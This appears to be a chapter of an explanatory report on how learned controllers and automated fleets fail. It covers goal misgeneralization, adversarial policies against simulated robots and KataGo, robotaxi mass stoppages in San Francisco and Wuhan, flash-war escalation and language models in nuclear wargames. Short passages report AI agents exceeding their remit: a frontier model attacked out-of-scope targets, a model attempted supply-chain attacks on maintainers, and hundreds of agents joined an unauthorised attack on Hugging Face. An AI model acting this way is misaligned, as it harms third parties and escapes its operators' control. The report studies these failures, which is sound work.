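A controller can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

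The researchers then put the coin in random places. The controller still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

But the controller could also have learned to go to the wall. To test this, the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Another part of the training software, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

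A controller can learn the wrong goal even when that goal matches the reward imperfectly. In another game, the controller earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The controller made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

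This resembles the radar network that learned to recognise vehicles by the ground around them, but a wrong goal can be more dangerous in a machine that acts. A drone whose flying skills fail in new conditions may crash in a field, while one that still flies well but has learned the wrong goal can steer around obstacles and reach the wrong building.

More varied training fixed the CoinRun problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the controller coped with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a controller that had seen coins only at the right-hand end in training but kept learning in the test levels, without reward.

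These fixes were easy to design because the researchers had created the coincidence themselves and knew what to vary. A combat simulator might contain hundreds of coincidences that nobody has noticed. If its missile launchers always stand inside fenced compounds, a drone might learn to attack whatever is inside a fence. Letting a weapon keep learning in the field would leave little time for testing, as with Scaleout's frequent retraining.

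Far larger systems can also go beyond their assignments. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, had attacked out-of-scope targets in some simulated runs. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests with similar results.

### Opponents trained to find weak points

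An opponent can look for situations where a controller fails and then create them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) (a policy is a controller's rule for choosing actions). In one game, a runner tried to cross a finish line and a blocker tried to stop it. Other researchers had already trained the runner by self-play, in which a controller practises against earlier versions of its opponent.

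Gleave and colleagues left the runner unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker, rewarding it for winning. The blocker could only move its own body, which the runner could see, and could not directly alter the runner's software or sensor readings. After less than 3% as much training as the runner had received, the new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

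The researchers then fed the runner a fixed, ordinary position for the blocker, so that it could no longer see what the blocker was really doing:

| | Games won by the ordinary blocker | Games won by the new blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

When the runner was blinded, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never lost to the new one. The new blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, not because it was good at blocking. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain its wins, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

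More training helped the runner only against the attack it had trained on. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the new blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and got another blocker that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. They saw this as some progress, because the attacker could no longer win just by confusing the runner.

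The method worked less well in a sumo game where falling over meant losing, and the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three humanoid victims. The attacker also has to practice against the controller it is attacking, in this case for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores in a simulator. An army would first need a captured drone or a good copy of its software to practice against. The victim also has to stay the same during the attack, which is realistic for weapons because developers normally test a safety-critical system and then freeze it.

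The humanoid robots were not especially capable, but attacks on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, showed that a stronger system can have the same weakness. In a cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. A human player could see the danger coming, but KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones.

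*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. Two gave KataGo extra training against attacks, and the third replaced its network with one of a different design, in case the old design had caused the weakness. All three versions were still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Go should be an easy place to solve this problem because, unlike a battlefield, it has fixed rules and does not require a program to play worse against ordinary opponents to resist unusual ones. A high win rate against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a weapon would do against an enemy who has studied it.

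### From the simulator to the aircraft

Most of the controllers described so far learned and failed inside simulators. Developers of military systems also rely on simulators, because reinforcement learning takes millions of attempts and they can't crash real aircraft that many times. The simulation gap is the difference between how a controller performs in the simulator and how it performs on the real machine.

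Part of the gap comes from small errors in the simulated physics, which build up over time. Suppose a simulator leaves out drag that would slow the real aircraft by 0.1 metres per second every second. The real aircraft would be 5 metres behind the simulated one after 10 seconds, and 500 metres behind after 100 seconds. A controller that measures its own position can correct for much of this. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward in the simulator, including moves that work only because the physics is wrong.

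The best-known test of learned air combat took place entirely in simulation. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that the teams first fought five programs written by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). APL, which hosted the event, reports that software from the winning team, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Heron had trained the software by reinforcement learning.

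Five fights against one pilot is a small sample. Software with a 55% chance of winning each fight would win all five about 5% of the time. The simulation also made shooting easier. Fortune (2020) reported that each aircraft's gun was essentially a laser beam, which hits whatever it points at. A real cannon shell takes roughly a second to travel 900 metres, and a jet can fly about 200 metres in that time. Software that had learned to point straight at its opponent would have to learn to aim ahead of it.

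Col. Daniel Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, told Fortune that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". During the broadcast, DARPA officials said that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Ilachinski had already warned in *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017) that it was hard to make a system developed and tested in static, structured surroundings perform in changing, unstructured ones.

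DARPA (2020) announced that its air-combat programme would move on from simulation and measure how much pilots trusted the software. By 2024, according to *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, a successor version had flown in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety monitor that could override the learned software. These flights replaced simulated physics with real air, engines and sensors, but they could not fully reproduce an enemy's behaviour, because the pilots on both sides of a practice fight follow safety rules and want everyone to land safely.

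## How one failure spreads through a network of machines

The controllers in the previous section failed on their own or against a single opponent. In a group, a machine can also fail because of the others, in four main ways. One machine can pass false data to others. Many machines can share a flawed model or software update. The machines can together overload a service they all use, such as a control room that responds to their queries. One machine's movement can disturb its neighbours, for example by blocking their way.

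### How large a cascade gets

Suppose each failed machine makes R others fail on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If each failure causes R more on average, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, counting the first. That is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a failure may keep spreading until there are no more machines it can reach.

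R depends on how many machines each one can affect and how likely each of those is to fail as a result. If a drone sends its target reports to four others, and each has a 20% chance of accepting a false report and passing it on in the same way, R is 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, and the expected total is 5 failures. If the designers add a fifth recipient for each drone, R becomes 1 and the expected total is no longer finite, even though each drone is as reliable as before.

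Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. Suppose R is 0.9 and the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. About 41% of first failures cause no others, and about 64% of cascades involve three machines or fewer. The average is still 10 because a few cascades are very large. An operator who has seen a dozen small incidents could easily conclude that large ones don't happen.

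This model assumes that R stays constant and that there are always more machines to reach. In a real fleet, however, R can rise during a cascade if the remaining machines have to take over the work of those that failed, and it falls once few working machines are left.

### False data passed from machine to machine

Machines often share measurements because the average of several readings is usually more accurate than any one of them. But a sensor stuck on one value can pull the whole group's estimate toward that value.

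Suppose five drones are estimating how far north of a road a vehicle is. The vehicle is on the road, so the right answer is 0 metres, and four drones start with that estimate. The fifth has a faulty sensor and always reports 100 metres. In every round, each working drone replaces its estimate with the average of all five. If x is the working drones' current estimate, then:

New estimate = (4x + 100) ÷ 5 = 0.8x + 20

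| Rounds of averaging | Estimate of the four working drones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 metres |
| 1 | 20 metres |
| 5 | 67 metres |
| 10 | 89 metres |
| 20 | 99 metres |

The working drones keep moving toward the faulty one because it never moves toward them. A bigger group slows this down but doesn't prevent it. With 50 drones, the gap shrinks by 2% per round, so the group covers 90% of the distance in about 114 rounds, or less than 12 seconds at ten rounds a second.

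The fault also gets harder to spot. At the start, the faulty drone's estimate differs from the others by 100 metres, which a simple comparison would catch. After ten rounds the difference is only 11 metres, and the estimates seem to confirm one another.

The result depends on the drones using their own sensors only at the start. If each one keeps measuring and gives its own reading half the weight, the working drones settle at about 17 metres. This is much better, though 17 metres could still put a strike on the wrong vehicle. (Using the median instead of the average would ignore a single stuck value.)

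An honest report can do damage too, if it arrives twice. Take the detector from the earlier example, which finds 95% of targets, wrongly flags 1% of other objects and searches a place where one object in 1,000 is a target. A single alarm there has about a 9% chance of being right. Now suppose that one drone raises an alarm and sends it to two others, and both forward it to a fourth. If the fourth drone's software treats the two messages as independent sightings, it multiplies the odds by 95 twice:

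(1 ÷ 999) × 95 × 95 = about 9 to 1

The software now gives a 90% chance that the object is a target. The right figure is still 9%, because only one drone has seen it. To avoid the mistake, the software would need data showing that both messages came from the same observation.

Software agents can spread a course of action in a similar way. According to the research organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

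### A flaw that every machine carries

Engineers often protect a system against single faults by having three machines vote. Suppose each machine is wrong 1% of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least two are wrong together. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = about 0.03%

If three machines each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them fails less than a thirtieth as often as one machine. But suppose that a tenth of each machine's failures have a cause that affects all three. These shared failures make the vote fail 0.1% of the time, and the other failures, which affect each machine 0.9% of the time, add about 0.02 percentage points.

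| Share of failures that all three have in common | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 0.12% |
| All | 1% |

Adding more machines does little to reduce the failures they share. With five machines voting and a tenth of failures shared, the majority is still wrong about 0.1% of the time. To lower that rate, designers have to make the machines differ from one another.

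Engineers who use learned controllers usually copy one network, or one update, to every machine. The copies then tend to fail together, as the three drones in the earlier example did when they mislabeled the same truck.

Sharing a flaw doesn't necessarily change the average number of failures. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 drones fail each day, and the army almost never loses more than 25. If all the failures come from one shared cause, all 1,000 drones fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The army loses 10 drones a day on average in both cases. A few spares can cover the independent failures, but spares with the same flaw are useless when the whole fleet fails.

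Correlated failures have long occurred in ordinary computer systems. Toyota once had to suspend its plants in Japan because the servers that processed parts orders ran out of disk space during maintenance. The company could not switch to its backups, because they ran on the same system and failed in a similar way. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) therefore overstates how new the risk is when it describes correlated failure in robotaxis as having no analogue in conventional transport.

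### Overload of a shared service

Machines can also fail together when each of them works as designed but they all need help at once. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis normally sends 50 requests a minute to a remote centre whose staff can answer 80. A blackout then raises the number to 200. The backlog grows by 120 requests a minute:

(200 − 80) × 10 = 1,200 requests waiting after ten minutes

A car that asks for help at that point will wait 15 minutes, because staff need that long to answer the 1,200 requests ahead of it. If demand then falls to 60 requests a minute, staff can reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute, so they need another hour to clear what built up in ten minutes.

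The backlog grows faster if waiting cars create more requests. A stopped car can block a lane and leave other cars needing advice. Suppose every ten waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. The backlog after ten minutes is then about 2,060 instead of 1,200. When demand from the blackout falls to 60 requests a minute, the waiting cars still add about 206, so the total is 266 and the backlog keeps growing. With these numbers, staff can catch up only if fewer than 200 cars are waiting when the blackout eases. Otherwise the overload continues after its original cause has gone, until so many cars have stopped that few are left to make new requests.

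The numbers are invented, but according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a poor approach to remote assistance could also create spiralling delays in real fleets, longer than a shortage of capacity alone would cause.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). When one of these cars can't determine with confidence how to proceed, it automatically sends a request for advice to a remote worker. The worker can indicate the safest action but doesn't take over the driving, and the car then usually continues by itself.

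Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the failure to a backlog of requests for human confirmation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, so the driving software could clearly handle them. But the outage produced many requests in a short time, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

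The trouble built up over hours. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Requests increased as the outage continued into the evening.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reconstructs part of the day from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m., Waymo was still telling reporters that its cars were serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive told the mayor that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

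Waymo's data for the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says that these were stops of two minutes or more. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. Some of them must therefore have stopped more than once. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. The number of stoppages also needs some care, because Waymo told the regulator that it could not always tell, without manually reviewing each stop, whether a car had needed the help it received.

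According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had stopped the cars.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to report the problem, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

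Outsiders can't put Waymo's real figures into the backlog model because the company has not published how many requests arrived per minute or how many its staff could answer. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But its representatives would not tell the hearing how many remote workers it had per car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

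The main evidence for this explanation is therefore Waymo's own account. Axios reported that several experts first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile-phone links between the cars and the remote centre. Lost links may have contributed, but a backlog fits the other evidence better because the problems grew gradually and the hotline also slowed down.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the software's rules determined when the cars would stop and ask for help, and those rules were safe only while someone could answer quickly. Either a larger staff or a different rule could have prevented the backlog.

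Waymo responded by sending the whole fleet an update that gives the cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. But in November 2026, its cars held up traffic during flooding in San Francisco, and the company suspended all service in the city before the next storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

### Machines in each other's way

Photographs from the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. GSMinfo mentions six at one junction near Fisherman's Wharf and seven on a road at Alamo Square. Suppose seven cars are waiting in a single line and each has asked remote staff for advice. Only the front car can move, so if staff answer the other six first, no car moves until the seventh answer. Stanford CIS pointed out that such a jam is hard to clear if staff deal with each car separately, since they may need to free certain cars in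 a particular order.

Movement can spread a disturbance even when nothing has stopped. Picture 20 drones following a leader in a line, each adjusting its position to the drone ahead. The leader drifts one metre off course. If every follower overcorrects by 10%, the error grows by a factor of 1.1 at each drone:

1.1²⁰ = about 6.7 metres at the last drone

If every follower undercorrects by 10%, the last drone moves only about 12 centimetres. Someone who tested the first design with two drones would see an error of 1.1 metres instead of 1 and might dismiss it. In a long line with 5 metres between drones, the same behaviour could cause a collision.

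A machine that partly fails can be more disruptive than one that fails completely. Suppose a drone's motors weaken but its radio still signals that it is working normally. If its neighbours are programmed to stay close, they will slow down with it. If the radio had also failed, they might have dropped the drone from the group and flown on.

### Wuhan, March 2026

The largest robotaxi stoppage in China took place in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026 and involved cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*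 (2026). The Next Web puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, so at least a tenth of it may have failed, depending on how many cars were on the road.

Many cars stopped in traffic lanes. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car halted on an elevated ring road. His trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because other vehicles were passing close by. After half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". Police said nobody was injured, though videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

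One passenger said that the emergency button repeatedly cut off the call and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another reached someone within seconds of pressing the button and was told that the network had failed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The police called it a suspected system failure and said the investigation would continue. On 2 April, a city transport official promised to make the findings public, but the investigators have not published them. In July, Bloomberg found that the government had not explained the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported that by early September Apollo Go still had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

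The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at the same time. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states as fact that the cars lost their connection and that this triggered their minimum-risk procedure, which made them stop where they were. But it gives no source, and the passengers' accounts of a network fault come from recorded messages and customer service.

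Simultaneous stopping is also weaker evidence than Zhu suggests. A faulty update to the driving software or bad map data from a central server could also stop many cars at once. Like a network failure, either would be a common-cause failure. The cause matters for repairs, because a second network connection would not have helped against a faulty update.

If the cars did lose their connection, their fallback of stopping made things worse. When one car fails, stopping is often the safest choice, and the traffic behind it can usually get past, but a hundred stopped cars can block a city's main roads. Analysts made this point in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), which says the design may not have accounted for the effect of a mass stoppage on traffic. A draft Chinese standard now requires cars to handle a lost connection using their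 onboard systems.

The failure also affected companies whose cars had kept running. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to unnamed sources cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to another city. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg's sources later said that regulators had finished an industry-wide review in late June and some cities were issuing permits again. Apollo Go returned to outlying parts of Wuhan in August, about four months after the stoppage.

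### How far this applies to weapons

The San Francisco failure is most relevant to weapons that need a person's approval. Suppose one operator has to approve every strike by 40 drones and needs 30 seconds for each. If all 40 reach a column of vehicles and request approval at the same time, the last one receives a response after 20 minutes. A Waymo car could wait at the junction, but a drone with ten minutes of battery left can't wait that long. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether a drone that receives no response in time will return, crash or strike. If they choose to let it strike, it becomes an autonomous weapon whenever the operator is overloaded.

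Weapons that work without a connection avoid this problem and the one that probably stopped the cars in Wuhan. The Swedish drone described earlier reportedly completed its mission without communicating. But without a connection, nobody can call back a fleet of such drones if they all carry a flawed update.

The robotaxi cases provide little evidence about false target reports, because in both cities the cars stopped, and nobody has reported that one car acted on false data from another. A swarm that shares target reports could instead attack the wrong thing, which is a worse failure. The averaging and double-counting examples show how this could happen under particular rules, but not how often it happens in real swarms, whose software may already include checks against it.

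Failure rates from robotaxis don't apply to military fleets either, even where the mechanism is the same. A city has a major blackout by accident every few years, and the robotaxi company can study what happened before the next one. An enemy who learns that a fleet depends on one radio link can jam it on the day of an attack, and can also use decoys to flood the fleet's operators with requests. An army therefore can't assume that a shared part will rarely fail just because it rarely failed in peacetime.

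## How opposing automated systems can escalate a conflict

Waymo and Baidu each controlled their entire fleet, so each could study what had gone wrong and take its cars off the road. When two armies' machines meet, nobody controls both sides, and neither army can find out beforehand how the machines will interact.

### Systems that nobody can test together

An army can test its weapons against each other or against a guess at the enemy's software, but not against the actual software, which the enemy keeps hidden. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, argued in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that each side has to keep its software secret to prevent countermeasures, so nobody can know what will happen when the weapons confront one another.

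In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using programs that reacted to each other's prices, so whenever one raised its price for an out-of-print book, the other did too. The book usually sold for about $50. Within a week one seller was asking $23,698,655.93, and nobody had noticed until then. Someone who had seen both pricing rules could have predicted this with simple arithmetic, but neither seller knew the other's rule.

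### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, is the best-known proponent of the idea that automated weapons could start or widen a war in this way. He calls it a "flash war". The argument in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) runs roughly as follows:

1. Fast reactions are an advantage in combat, so armies hand more decisions to machines.
2. When their rivals do the same, the fighting becomes too fast for people to follow, and commanders lose effective control of it.
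3. At some point a machine does something that nobody intended, such as firing at a false target.
4. The other side's machines respond as if to an attack, the first side's machines respond to that, and the clash grows.
5. Nothing interrupts the exchange, because battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that suspend trading when a share price moves too quickly.

Good evidence supports the first step. Israel's Iron Dome, the American Phalanx gun and the German Mantis gun already fire automatically at incoming rockets, missiles or shells, because a person would take too long. Bruce Jette, a US Army acquisitions official, said of a targeting system for tanks, "It's a lot faster than me." The false targets described earlier also make the third step plausible.

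The fourth step is the weakest, because fast responses need not be larger than the actions that provoked them, and the clash grows only if they are.

### Growth and speed

Suppose the first action has a level of 1, on a scale such as the number of shots fired, and each response is k times the action before it. Then:

Level after n responses = kⁿ

If each response multiplies the level of conflict by 1.2, the level after ten responses is about 6.2 times the initial level. With a multiplier of 0.8, the conflict dies down, falling to about 0.11 times the initial level after ten responses.

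The table shows the level the clash reaches if commanders need five minutes to understand what is happening and stop it.

| Time per response | Responses in five minutes | Level if k = 0.8 | Level if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| 10 seconds | 30 | 0.001 | 237 |

When each response is 1.2 times the size of the last (k = 1.2), faster machines make the clash much worse because more responses happen before people can act. When k is 0.8, each response is smaller than the last, and faster machines end the clash sooner.

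Two opposing automated systems will probably respond to attacks in different proportions. If one army's system responds with 0.9 times the force it receives and the other's with 1.3 times, each full exchange multiplies the level of force by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. After ten exchanges, the force is about 4.8 times its initial level. The first army could test its own system thoroughly, find that it always responds with less force than it receives, and still end up in a growing fight. To prevent that, its system would have to respond with less than about 0.77 times the force it receives, a limit the army can't calculate without knowing the enemy's ratio.

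Sensor errors can also push k above 1. Suppose both armies program their machines to respond with 0.9 times the force they detect, but the sensors overestimate that force by 20%. The real k is then 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, although both armies intended restraint.

In a real conflict k would not stay constant. It might jump when people die, and it has to fall when ammunition runs out.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

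The standard account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Traders were already nervous that day because of economic news from Europe. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, recalled in *Crash Cart* (2010) that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

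This rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands m times, those trades would make up 0.09 × m of the previous minute's volume, so this loop alone would have a k above 1 only if m exceeded 11. But buyers were also withdrawing. By 2:45 p.m., orders to buy SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

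Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors looking to reduce their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 E-Mini contracts, while those looking to add to theirs bought about 50,000. The selling firm accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the disruption to other exchanges within minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers came in, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 (report quoted in Drum, 2010). The E-Mini recovered first, then SPY. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., while prices rose.

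The regulators concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset, according to the extracts in Misunderstood Finance (2010). Prices rose even though the original seller was still selling, which suggests that interrupting the loop mattered more than removing its trigger, although one crash can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the pause covered only one market, and a second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time.

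### Where the market comparison breaks down

The Flash Crash supports part of Scharre's argument because it shows that programs can follow their instructions and still, within minutes, produce a result nobody wanted.

Markets recovered from the 2010 flash crash after CME paused trading in E-Mini futures, but there is much less reason to expect a similar recovery in war. CME could stop every E-Mini trader at once because they all used its exchange and had accepted its rules. Two armies have no common operator. If one side pauses by itself, the other may keep shooting, so each has a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Falling prices also attract bargain buyers, while nothing comparable draws an army toward restraint. Regulators later spent months studying trading data to establish what had happened, whereas after a clash each army would have only its own records and good reason to distrust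 the other's.

In other respects, the comparison with automated trading makes escalation look too easy. A trading program can place thousands of orders a minute, but a missile takes time to reach its target and an army can fire it only once. Many military units are also too far apart to respond to each other within seconds.

Rivals could try to agree on a substitute for the common operator. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" would be feasible, drawing on Cold War confidence-building measures.

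### RAND's wargame

The American research organisation RAND used a wargame to explore how automation would affect deterrence, and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players fought a simulated conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. Giving machines more freedom to fire makes a threat look more serious, because fewer people remain who might hold back. But it also leaves fewer people to stop a mistake at the point in a crisis when one would be most dangerous.

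RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. It expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. In the feedback model, an army that misses such a signal keeps responding at the same k even though its opponent has lowered its k.

The report is exploratory by its own description, and a single wargame can't show how often such escalation would occur. People also tend to act more readily in games than in reality.

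### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Armed forces are exploring the use of these models for analysis and advice, though drones use different software to select targets. Researchers can also run the models through the same crisis many times.

In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, eight simulated countries, each run by a language model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five of the tested models escalated at first and that their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues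 found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Each side also announced what it intended to do but could act differently. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced one side's chosen action with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to that side.

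At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear step, such as an alert, a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

How far a crisis went depended on which models were playing. Payne compared three games that used the same scenario, about a threatened alliance:

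| Players | Highest step that either side took | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 on both sides | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40 turns |

One game per pairing is very little evidence. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself in this scenario would have thought it much safer than it was against Claude. An army that can test its software only against copies of that software could make the same mistake.

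GPT-5.2 also behaved differently as a deadline approached. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme nuclear action and the simulated accident turned it into all-out war.

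Payne's games were turn-based, so they did not test the effect of speed. They provide evidence about whether responses grow, which depends on k in the feedback model.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models standalone multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a game. Across 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of those choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

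That looks far milder than Payne's 95%, but the two figures count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³² = about 48%

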